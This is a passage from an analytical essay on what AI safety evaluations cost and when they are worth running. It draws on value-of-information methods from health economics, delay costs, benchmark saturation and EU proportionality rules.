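Most published cost figures cover only computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, collects figures up to April 2026. Two papers add newer figures for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) is about predicting a run's outcome before it ends, and *Video2World* (2026) tests how well agents build interactive simulations from videos.

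| Evaluation | What one run covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks (HELM, 2022) | One model, 42 sets of tasks | $85 to $10,926 |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | One agent, whole benchmark | $8 to $2,829 |
| Software repairs involving images (SWE-bench Multimodal) | One agent, whole benchmark | Over $2,200 for the costliest model |
| Simulations from videos (Video2World) | One agent, 222 tasks | About $3,100 for each of the two costliest models |
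| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | One agent, 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
| Reproducing research papers (PaperBench) | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 |

The cost of running a single benchmark varies widely with the model, the software that lets it act, and how long it may work. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a set of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may therefore have to pay for several set-ups.

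Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs would cost roughly $320,000. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row.

Even $320,000 is small compared with the basic test's EVSI of $25.6m, so computing costs would give a developer facing that decision little reason not to test, though they might stop an academic group or a small auditor. But these figures exclude the cost of staff to write the tasks and get the model to perform at its best, and tests of dangerous capabilities can use more computing than public benchmarks. AISI reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At Claude Opus 4.1's list price ($15 per million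 tokens read and $75 per million written), 300 million tokens would cost between $4,500 and $22,500.

### Experts and volunteers

Evaluators often pay people to attempt a task to find out how hard it is. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, pays $50 to $100 an hour plus performance bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). An eight-hour attempt therefore costs $400 to $2,000, and may fail. In one of METR's task collections, 61% of attempts succeeded, and only 110 of the 189 tasks had at least one success.

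METR estimates that 31 tasks in its current suite would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured the time for only five of them, probably in part because of the expense. These long tasks matter most for the newest models.

Some evaluations need people who are harder to find. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, researchers recruited 24 people with experience in the relevant fields, many from leading AI companies and universities. They paid each person for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the task began.

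Expert time can cost far more than computing. One pass through RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, costs $140 to $840 in computing. The human comparison took 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost $28,000 to $142,000 at the hourly rates above. But METR has to pay for those attempts only once and can compare every later model with them.

Trials with human participants cost even more. If all 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had attended every session, they would have worked almost 24,000 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, that is about $480,000 before paying for a laboratory, materials or staff. With 310 people per group, the size needed to detect a doubling of the odds, wages alone would come to about $1.9m.

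GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the novice trial, argues that talent is scarcer than funding, especially people who can manage the operations. Time is also a constraint. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, the experiments and the interpretation could take weeks to months.

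### What a delay costs

Waiting for a result can cost more than the test. As in the treatment example, a late result can help only for the time the decision has left to run. Suppose the developer offers the restricted version during testing, a new model replaces this one after a year, and the benefits and harms would build up evenly over that year. Each week of testing then reduces the EVSI by 1/52 of its full value, or about $0.6m for the rigorous test.

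If both tests gave their results at once, the rigorous test's ENBS would be $24.8m and the basic test's would be $23.6m. A two-week delay in the rigorous test's results would eliminate this $1.2m advantage, and an eight-week delay would reduce its ENBS to $19.9m.

A developer that withholds the model completely also gives up the benefits of the restricted version. If those benefits are worth $500m a year, eight weeks of waiting costs a further $77m, more than twice what the test is worth. Releasing a restricted version during testing is therefore valuable even if the developer expects to lift the restrictions.

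A recent delay at Anthropic shows what an analyst would need to know to estimate the cost of a real delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training and long before release, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

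A pause can delay later models by much less than its own length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The pause applies to one pretraining run while other research continues.

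Anthropic is also trying a shorter, 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. If the company kept doing this for every new model, then under the same forecast it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The analyst would then need to estimate how much value the new model adds over the existing ones, which stay on sale. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue for July to September was $17bn. Suppose the new model would raise that by a tenth, or about $130m a week. A six-week delay would cost $785m in sales, and a three-day delay would cost $56m.

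The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales because serving customers takes a lot of computing. But the cost also includes the work that reassigned employees would otherwise have done. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. The public would lose less than the company if rivals' models are nearly as good.

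A delay can also have benefits. If the dangerous capabilities in the forecast would cause $10bn of harm a year, delaying them by two and a half days would avoid about $68m of harm. Any improvement in the finished model's safety, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, would add to that benefit. These figures are all too uncertain to tell whether the pause cost the public anything on balance.

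Testing adds no delay if it fits into a wait that would happen anyway. Amodei has proposed a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Eight weeks of laboratory work would fit into that period, so a trial could inform the decision on whether to use the model internally with little delay. It would still be too slow to inform a release planned during that period. GovAI's author makes a similar point about commercial schedules and suggests running trials separately, ideally every six months, to check whether quicker tests can be trusted. Such a trial would mostly inform decisions about later models, so its value depends on how long its results apply.

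### When a result goes out of date

*Reliability of AI Agents*, by Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito, presents a formal model of this question for an agent already in use. In the model, the agent's reliability changes over time, partly through deliberate repairs and partly for reasons the firm can't determine from its records. The firm can pay reviewers to score a batch of the agent's work.

A score is useful only if it leads to repairs, so its value depends on how many repairs the firm can make. Suppose an agent has two suspected faults. Exactly one is real and will cost the firm 10 unless it is repaired, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can make only one repair has an even chance of picking the real fault, for an expected gain of 4. A test that identifies the real fault raises the gain to 9, so the test is worth 5. The test is worth only 1 to a firm that can make both repairs, because that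 firm would gain 8 without testing, and it is worth nothing to a firm that can make no repairs.

For the timing of tests, Zhang and Esposito use an approximation. The loss from acting on a wrong estimate rises with the square of the error, at a rate of k a week. Unexplained changes add q to the variance of the firm's estimate each week, so over an interval of h weeks they add qh/2 on average. If each batch costs c and measures reliability accurately, the average weekly cost that depends on the interval is:

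c / h + k × q × h / 2

Frequent testing increases the first term and infrequent testing the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

h = √(2c / (kq))

The interval should double if a batch costs four times as much, and halve if drift is four times as fast. The approximation also assumes that the firm can make any repair it wants, at a cost proportional to the repair's size.

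Zhang and Esposito had data from a firm whose agent conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer, so the raw average hardly moved. The scores showed a rise in reliability, of 0.53 standard deviations, only after they were adjusted for who did the scoring.

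The largest change around any software update was 0.20 standard deviations. If the firm stopped testing and made no updates, its uncertainty would grow to that size after about five weeks. The 95% interval is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about how fast reliability drifts. Much of the drift came from one jump in late May that no recorded update explains, and without that jump the data are consistent with no drift between updates. A firm might therefore do better to test after every known change, and at intervals in between, than to test only on a fixed schedule.

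The authors could not calculate the best interval because they did not observe c, the cost of a batch, or k, which sets the loss from misjudging reliability. But they report that the firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If that is the cost of a batch, the formula implies that testing every two weeks is best when misjudging reliability by 0.20 standard deviations costs the firm about $9,700 a week. That figure ranges from about $2,200 to $43,000 over the 95% interval for the rate of drift. A manager might know whether the true loss is in that range, even without knowing k.

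The data also don't show what the testing achieved. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm updated the live agent only three times in five months, so a lack of repairs may have limited progress more than a lack of findings. In September, there were 428 fewer complaints about interviews than the trend in other complaints would suggest. At $100 to handle each complaint, the testing would cover the cost of its reviewers if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. However, September was a favourable month, and nobody recorded which findings led to which repairs.

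### Noticing a threshold too late

A developer that tests successive models faces a similar problem, because the test may be too easy for the newest model. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates how late an evaluator would notice that models had crossed a danger threshold, set at a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about two weeks.

Bova assumes that the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, as it had in earlier data. From the same data, Bova estimates that the cost of running a task doubles when its length doubles. If an attempt at an eight-hour task costs $20, an attempt at a task on the threshold costs about $730. If prices stayed constant, the cost of testing models on the longest tasks they can handle would more than triple every year.

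A full evaluation in the simulation includes tasks on which the current model's chance of success ranges from 10% to 90%. When the budget is too small, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. Bova then compares two ways of reading the results. One fits a curve to the success rates at different task lengths and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This method detects the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The other adds up the success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, which resembles how developers often set thresholds. With a reduced budget, this method detects the crossing late or never, because a model can't earn points on tasks that the evaluator has dropped.

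The comparison favors the curve because the simulation generates its results from the same kind of curve. Real models may do unexpectedly well or badly on long tasks, which would make estimates based on shorter ones wrong. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the weighted score is weak than that the curve is accurate. If a developer releases a model every three months, a nine-month lag would mean clearing three models that should have been flagged, each with $1bn of expected harm in the release example. That harm outweighs the few hundred dollars saved per attempt on the longest tasks.

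### Using a test suite again

Reuse can make an expensive test worthwhile. Suppose a more rigorous suite costs $10m to build and $1m to run on each model, and the extra rigour is worth $6.2m per release, as in the original example. The developer loses $4.8m if it uses the suite on only one model, but gains $0.4m with two models and $16m with five.

This works only while the suite can still distinguish between models. The tasks and answers must also stay out of the training data, since a model could otherwise pass from memory. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tracks the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved. As this share approaches 100%, the benchmark is close to saturation, where its tasks are too easy to reveal differences between the best systems.

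Saturation gradually reduces a safety test's value, because safe models trigger more false alarms as they improve at the old tasks. Suppose the basic test's specificity is 0.80 for the first release and falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 for the next three, while its sensitivity stays at 0.90. Its value per release then falls from $25.6m to $18.0m, $10.4m and $2.8m. The total is $56.8m, little more than half the $102.4m an analyst would get by multiplying the first value by four.

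Developers can replace easy tasks with harder ones, but this also takes work. In the latest version of its suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so more than half of the 228 tasks were new or revised. Very hard tasks stay useful for longer, although they may yield no information about the first few models if those models all fail.

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing for some older benchmarks of written answers by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by running only tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is dangerous, and this method removes the hardest tasks, which would reveal a new capability. A developer that used the method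 for a safety threshold could create the lag that Bova describes.

Sharing results spreads the cost of a test without shortening it. Hugging Face notes that a developer, an academic group and an auditor may each pay to run the same evaluation because the first to run it published only one score. If the developer published the result of every attempt, the others could spend their money on new tests or on checking a sample of the results.

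### Stopping at a chosen precision

AISI's optstop software reduces the number of attempts rather than the number of tasks. It stops collecting data when the estimate's credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the evaluation runs as planned. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, the software saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. It would have less to save when fewer attempts are planned, but each attempt on a long agent task may be expensive.

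The evaluator still has to choose how narrow the interval should be, and the right width depends on the decision the test will inform. Suppose a developer will restrict any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 20% of the time, and keeps testing until the margin of error is at most 9 percentage points. If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, the margin is nearly 10 points, so the developer would continue testing even though the true rate is almost certainly far above 20%. If another model succeeds in 21 of 100 attempts, the margin is 8 points, and the developer would stop even though the true rate could easily be on either side of the threshold.

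Under a rule based on the value of information, evaluators would stop testing the first model, because more attempts would almost never change the decision. They would keep testing the second only if the expected loss from a wrong choice, and the chance of correcting it, were large enough to justify more attempts and more delay. They should stop testing even a model near the threshold if it would do about as much good as harm.

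## Can rough inputs still guide a choice of evaluation?

A developer that can't estimate the harm from a release may still be able to judge whether the harm is above or below a certain figure. Break-even analysis finds the figure at which the best choice changes. NICE calls this figure the input's "switching value" and asks analysts who use one to show how far it is from their best estimate.

### Break-even figures for the two tests

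Keep the release example's 5% chance of danger and $40m cost of restriction, and suppose the rigorous test costs $8m more than the basic one, including delay. As before, it saves $3.7m by flagging fewer models. It also halves the share of models that are dangerous but pass, from 0.5% to 0.25%, which saves 0.25% of the expected harm, H. The two tests are equally good when:

$3.7m + 0.0025 × H = $8m

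This gives H = $4.3m / 0.0025, or about $1.7bn. If the harm is greater than that, the rigorous test is the better buy.

A test is also not useful if H is too high, because a clean result matters only if the developer would then release the model. One in 153 models that pass the basic test is dangerous, so the expected cost of releasing one is H/153. That exceeds the $40m cost of restriction once H is above about $6.1bn. For the rigorous test, the figure is one in 343 and the limit is about $13.7bn. Above that, the developer should restrict the model regardless of either test's result.

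A test stops being worth its price somewhat before it stops affecting the decision. If the basic test costs $2m and the rigorous one therefore costs $10m, a developer that will run at most one test should choose as follows.

| Expected harm if dangerous | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $250m | Release without testing |
| $250m to $1.7bn | Run the basic test |
| $1.7bn to $9.7bn | Run the rigorous test |
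| Above $9.7bn | Restrict without testing |

Suppose the developer knows only that the harm is between $1bn and $10bn, the range that Halstead and Righetti's risk model gave for computer worms. With a range that wide, the developer can't say how much either test is worth, but it can still choose between them. The rigorous test is at most $1.8m worse than the best choice, and that is if the harm is $1bn. The basic test could be $11m worse, and restricting the model without testing could be $23.6m worse. Unless the developer has reason to think the harm is near the bottom of the range, it should run the rigorous test.

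The break-even harm depends on the prior chance of danger. At 1%, the rigorous test is the better choice only if the harm exceeds $8.1bn, and at 10%, only if it exceeds $0.9bn. But the chance of danger multiplied by the break-even harm is between about $80m and $90m in all three cases. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether an unrestricted release would cause more than about $90m of harm on average, without estimating the chance and the harm separately.

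Break-even values work less well for the accuracy of a test. NICE advises against calculating these "switching values" for inputs that are closely correlated with other influential inputs, and it says sensitivity and specificity usually are. A developer that lowers the score at which a model is flagged will catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. A break-even value for sensitivity alone would not account for those false alarms.

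### Ruling a study out

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can rule out a study even when the harm is completely unknown. In the release example, the developer can always avoid the harm by restricting the model for $40m, so information about whether to restrict it can't be worth more than that. The developer can therefore reject a study that would cost $45m, including the cost of delay, without estimating the harm or the prior. The $40m limit doesn't hold if restrictions let some of the harm through or if the results would inform other decisions.

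Each decision has its own ceiling. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluates a programme that encourages new university students to live more healthily. The EVPI for the decision to develop and implement the programme was £39 per person, or about £18m for one year's intake of 464,891 British students. The EVPI for the decision to roll it out was £1.71 per person, or about £0.8m. A £1m study that served only one intake could be worth considering for the first decision, but not for the roll-out.

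### Which missing number to study first

When several inputs are uncertain, the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) shows which one is most worth studying. Suppose three inputs to the release decision each have two equally likely values. The harm is $1bn or $10bn, the chance of danger is 1% or 9%, and restriction costs $10m or $70m. At the average values, the best plan is to run the rigorous test.

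Learning the true harm would be worth $1.3m to the developer, learning the true chance of danger $1.6m, and learning the cost of restriction $7.6m. If restriction costs only $10m, the developer should restrict the model without paying for the rigorous test, but if it costs $70m, the test is worth far more than its price. With these ranges, the developer should start by finding out what users would lose under the restrictions, even though the harm is uncertain by a larger factor.

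Health economists use the same ranking to plan research. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* examined tests that detect kidney injury early. Over ten years, better information on the probabilities of illness and death was worth up to £19.3m, and information on costs was worth up to £9.0m. Better information on patients' quality of life was worth nothing because it would not have changed the decision.

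Quality of life mattered most in another case, a programme that checks whether patients recorded as allergic to penicillin really are. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* considers a further trial with 1,267 participants, costing £2.37m. If the trial recorded only clinical outcomes, its expected net benefit of sampling would be £17.2m. Also recording the same patients' costs and quality of life would raise this to £241.5m, about fourteen times as much.

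### Simplified calculations in health research

A ranking like this still needs a decision model. Funders without time to build one can use minimal modelling, which relies on a clinical study instead. Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues (2011) proposed this method in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*. Glynn, Gc and colleagues go further in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, using only information that researchers normally include in a funding application.

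The "rapid VOI" method has nine inputs. Four describe the treatment decision: the main outcome, the result expected under current care, the uncertain effect of the new treatment, and the number of patients each year. The fifth is the smallest improvement that would justify switching, which allows for side effects or extra costs. The other four are the study's cost, its duration, how long its results will stay useful, and the discount rate. A free online tool does the arithmetic.

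Glynn and colleagues applied the method to a proposed trial for people recovering from surgery on torn shoulder tendons. The trial would compare the usual four weeks in a sling with letting patients move the arm as soon as they feel able. The outcome was a score for pain and disability from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). In a pilot study, early movement lowered the score by 5.5 points on average, with a 95% interval from a 19.8-point reduction to an 8.7-point increase. This leaves a 22% chance that early movement is worse.

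The interval implies a standard deviation of about 7.3 points, so the EVPI formula for a normal prior gives 0.94 points per patient. About 9,000 people have the operation each year, so the annual total is roughly 8,500 points, close to the 8,584 from Glynn and colleagues' simulation. Glynn and colleagues assume the evidence would stay useful for 20 years but the trial would take 4.5 years to report, which leaves a discounted total of 87,727 points. The trial would cost £1.8m, or £21 for each point avoided. They estimate that each point is worth 0.00471 QALYs, so the cost is about £4,500 per QALY, far below NICE's threshold.

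This figure is the most favourable possible because it assumes the trial would remove all doubt. The planned trial had 319 patients per arm. If the pilot had 36 per arm, the formula for the expected value of sample information (EVSI) suggests that the trial would provide about 88% of the value of perfect information. The cost per QALY would rise only to about £5,100, so the assumption makes little difference here.

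The result is more sensitive to the smallest improvement that would justify switching, which Glynn and colleagues set at zero. If early movement had drawbacks that only an improvement of at least 6 points would outweigh, the value of perfect information would almost triple, to 249,555 points, because the pilot's estimate of 5.5 points is close to that threshold and the choice would be nearly even.

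The funding application to the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) included this analysis, and the NIHR funded the trial, although that doesn't show the analysis influenced the decision. Glynn and colleagues also describe a simpler option, in which a panel discusses what affects the value of research without calculating anything. An AI developer could do the same for each proposed evaluation. To calculate a value, it would need something like the pilot study's interval, and no such measurement exists for most severe harms.

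### When the model itself is wrong

The strongest objection to all these methods is structural uncertainty, or doubt about the form of the model. A break-even figure can be calculated to the nearest million dollars and still be wrong because the model leaves something out. The release example assumes that restrictions prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half, the three break-even figures double, to about $3.4bn, $12.2bn and $27.4bn. With $10bn of harm, the basic test is then worth $5.6m instead of nothing, and the rigorous test is worth $21.8m instead of $9.3m.

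Published health models show how much modelling choices can change the results. *Methods for information-sharing in network meta-analysis* compares several ways of combining evidence from related groups of patients to estimate the effect of an antibody treatment. In one set of analyses, the cost per QALY ranged from £20,542 to £55,316 depending on the method. The choice of method also changed the decision about whether to adopt the treatment and the priorities for research. Price, Welton and colleagues, in *Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects*, analysed four asthma treatments using three trials. Changing the assumed relationship between the treatments' effects changed the expected loss from a wrong decision by a factor of several hundred.

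The simplest response to rough inputs is to run the model under several sets of assumptions. NICE asks for a representative range of plausible scenarios that fit the evidence. It accepts implausible scenarios only to show that an uncertainty doesn't matter, for example when neither a zero cost nor a very large one would change the conclusion. If the same evaluation comes out best in every scenario, a decision-maker can choose it confidently. Otherwise, the decision-maker has to decide informally how much weight to give each scenario.

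Model averaging makes those weights explicit. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) compared two kinds of surgery for an aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the main artery from the heart. In the original model, the newer operation had a 1.1% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. That model included three effects on death rates that the data supported only weakly. One of them, the newer operation's effect on later deaths from the aneurysm, rested on six deaths in one group and one in the other. Removing all three effects raised the chance to 52%.

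The researchers then weighted all eight combinations of assumptions by how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. One standard penalty gave an average chance of 6.9%, and a stricter one gave 35%. They prefer the milder penalty because it favours models that predict well, but the gap between the results shows that averaging still relies partly on judgment, in the choice of weights. Experts would also have to judge which death rate for the older operation was more representative, because the data couldn't settle it. In the trial, 5% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 8% in hospital records.

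An AI developer that is unsure of an input has to average over the possibilities before working out what it would decide. Suppose it thinks restrictions are equally likely to prevent all or half of the $10bn of harm. On average they would prevent $7.5bn, so releasing a model that had passed the basic test would cause $49m more expected harm than restricting it. That exceeds the $40m cost of restriction, so the developer would restrict the model even if it passed, and the test is worth nothing. Valuing the test separately in each case gives nothing if restrictions prevent all the harm and $5.6m if they prevent half. The average of those values, $2.8m, is wrong because the developer has to decide without knowing which case it is in.

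A more basic problem is that nobody observes the final output of most decision models. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* warns that models that are equally plausible over the few years of a trial can give very different results over a lifetime. AI developers face a similar gap between test scores and harm after release. Model averaging also covers only the models somebody has thought of.

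Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, therefore work with a single model and estimate how wrong each part of it could be. Their example model predicts whether exercise prescriptions from doctors are cost-effective. They added 48 "discrepancy terms" to it, each representing the possible error in one step. They centred each term on zero and generally gave it a standard deviation equal to 5% of the quantity it corrected.

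| Version of the model | Mean net benefit per person | 95% interval | Chance of being cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| Rebuilt | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

If we treat these distributions as normal, the EVPI rises from roughly £45 per person in the original model to £134 with the discrepancy terms. The terms also showed that the model was weakest in the step that calculates how many people end up with each disease. The original model assumed that the share of people who exercise stays constant. Strong and colleagues rebuilt that step so that people gradually give up exercising, and the EVPI fell to about £55.

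The discrepancy terms showed which step was weak, but not which way the answer would move when the model was rebuilt. They were centred on zero, so they widened the interval but left the mean at £247, while the rebuilt model's mean was £71. The 5% figure was the researchers' judgment. Halving or doubling it for different groups of terms didn't change which step looked weakest, but Strong and colleagues acknowledge that a full estimate of the uncertainty would need a more careful method.

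Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, apply VOI to the discrepancy terms. The value of learning those terms is a rough upper limit on the value of improving the model. A developer could use this limit to decide whether to spend the next month on a better model of harm or on another evaluation, but the limit depends on the same judgments about how wrong the model might be.

None of these responses helps if possible losses have no upper limit, because the expected harm may then depend almost entirely on the most extreme cases, or may not be finite.

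### Proportionality under EU law

Regulators also have to decide how much testing to demand, and they can do so without putting a price on harm. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes what this could mean in practice. The two lead authors work at the European AI Office, which held workshops on the subject, but the paper gives their personal views.

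A proportionate evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. To be suitable, it must provide a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging suitability by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. They use "sensitive" to mean able to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance and "specific" to mean closely tied to the risk in question, not as terms for error rates.

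An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. If a regulator plots effectiveness against burden, the necessary evaluations form a frontier on which a more effective evaluation is always more burdensome. For an evaluation to be balanced, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit, so the regulator has to choose a suitable point on the frontier.

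Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three ways to test whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Evaluation | What it provides | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Directs the model to code with planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
| BountyBench | Resembles the work of security experts, with tasks from several stages of an attack | Higher, with several systems to set up |
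| CyberGym | Covers more flaws of more kinds, in realistic conditions | Apparently the highest |

They conclude that each method is on the frontier, because each offers levels of effectiveness that the others can't match at a lower burden. The comparison is qualitative and includes no costs or error rates. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, then one of the others if there are signs of higher risk. But the final choice between effectiveness and burden requires what they call "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

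VOI could inform that judgment, because a test's place on the frontier doesn't show whether its results would change a decision. Both tests in the release example could be on the frontier, since the basic test is cheaper and the rigorous test is more accurate. But the basic test has no value for the release decision if the harm is above $6.1bn, and the rigorous test has none if the harm is above $13.7bn.

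A cheap screening test can also be the best choice. Suppose one gives the model strong hints, and misses only 2% of dangerous models but also flags half of the safe ones. If the harm is $10bn, a clean result would justify release, and the test would be worth $9.0m. The rigorous test would be worth $9.3m but costs $10m. If the screening test costs $0.5m, it is the only one of the three worth buying, even though it raises far more false alarms than the others.

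A regulator could use break-even figures in the same way. If a test would cost more than it is worth at every plausible level of harm, that is good evidence that its burden is excessive. If the break-even level falls within the plausible range, the regulator has to judge whether the harm is likely to be above or below it.

Some of the legal considerations don't fit into the VOI calculation. Mougan and colleagues weigh the burden relative to the developer's size, whereas a dollar of cost counts the same for every company in a VOI calculation. They also give much weight to the precautionary principle, under which evaluators keep testing until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. In a VOI calculation, greater confidence has no value unless it could change a decision. A regulator that still wants greater confidence would have to name another decision that the results could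 inform, or accept the cost of the extra testing as a precaution.
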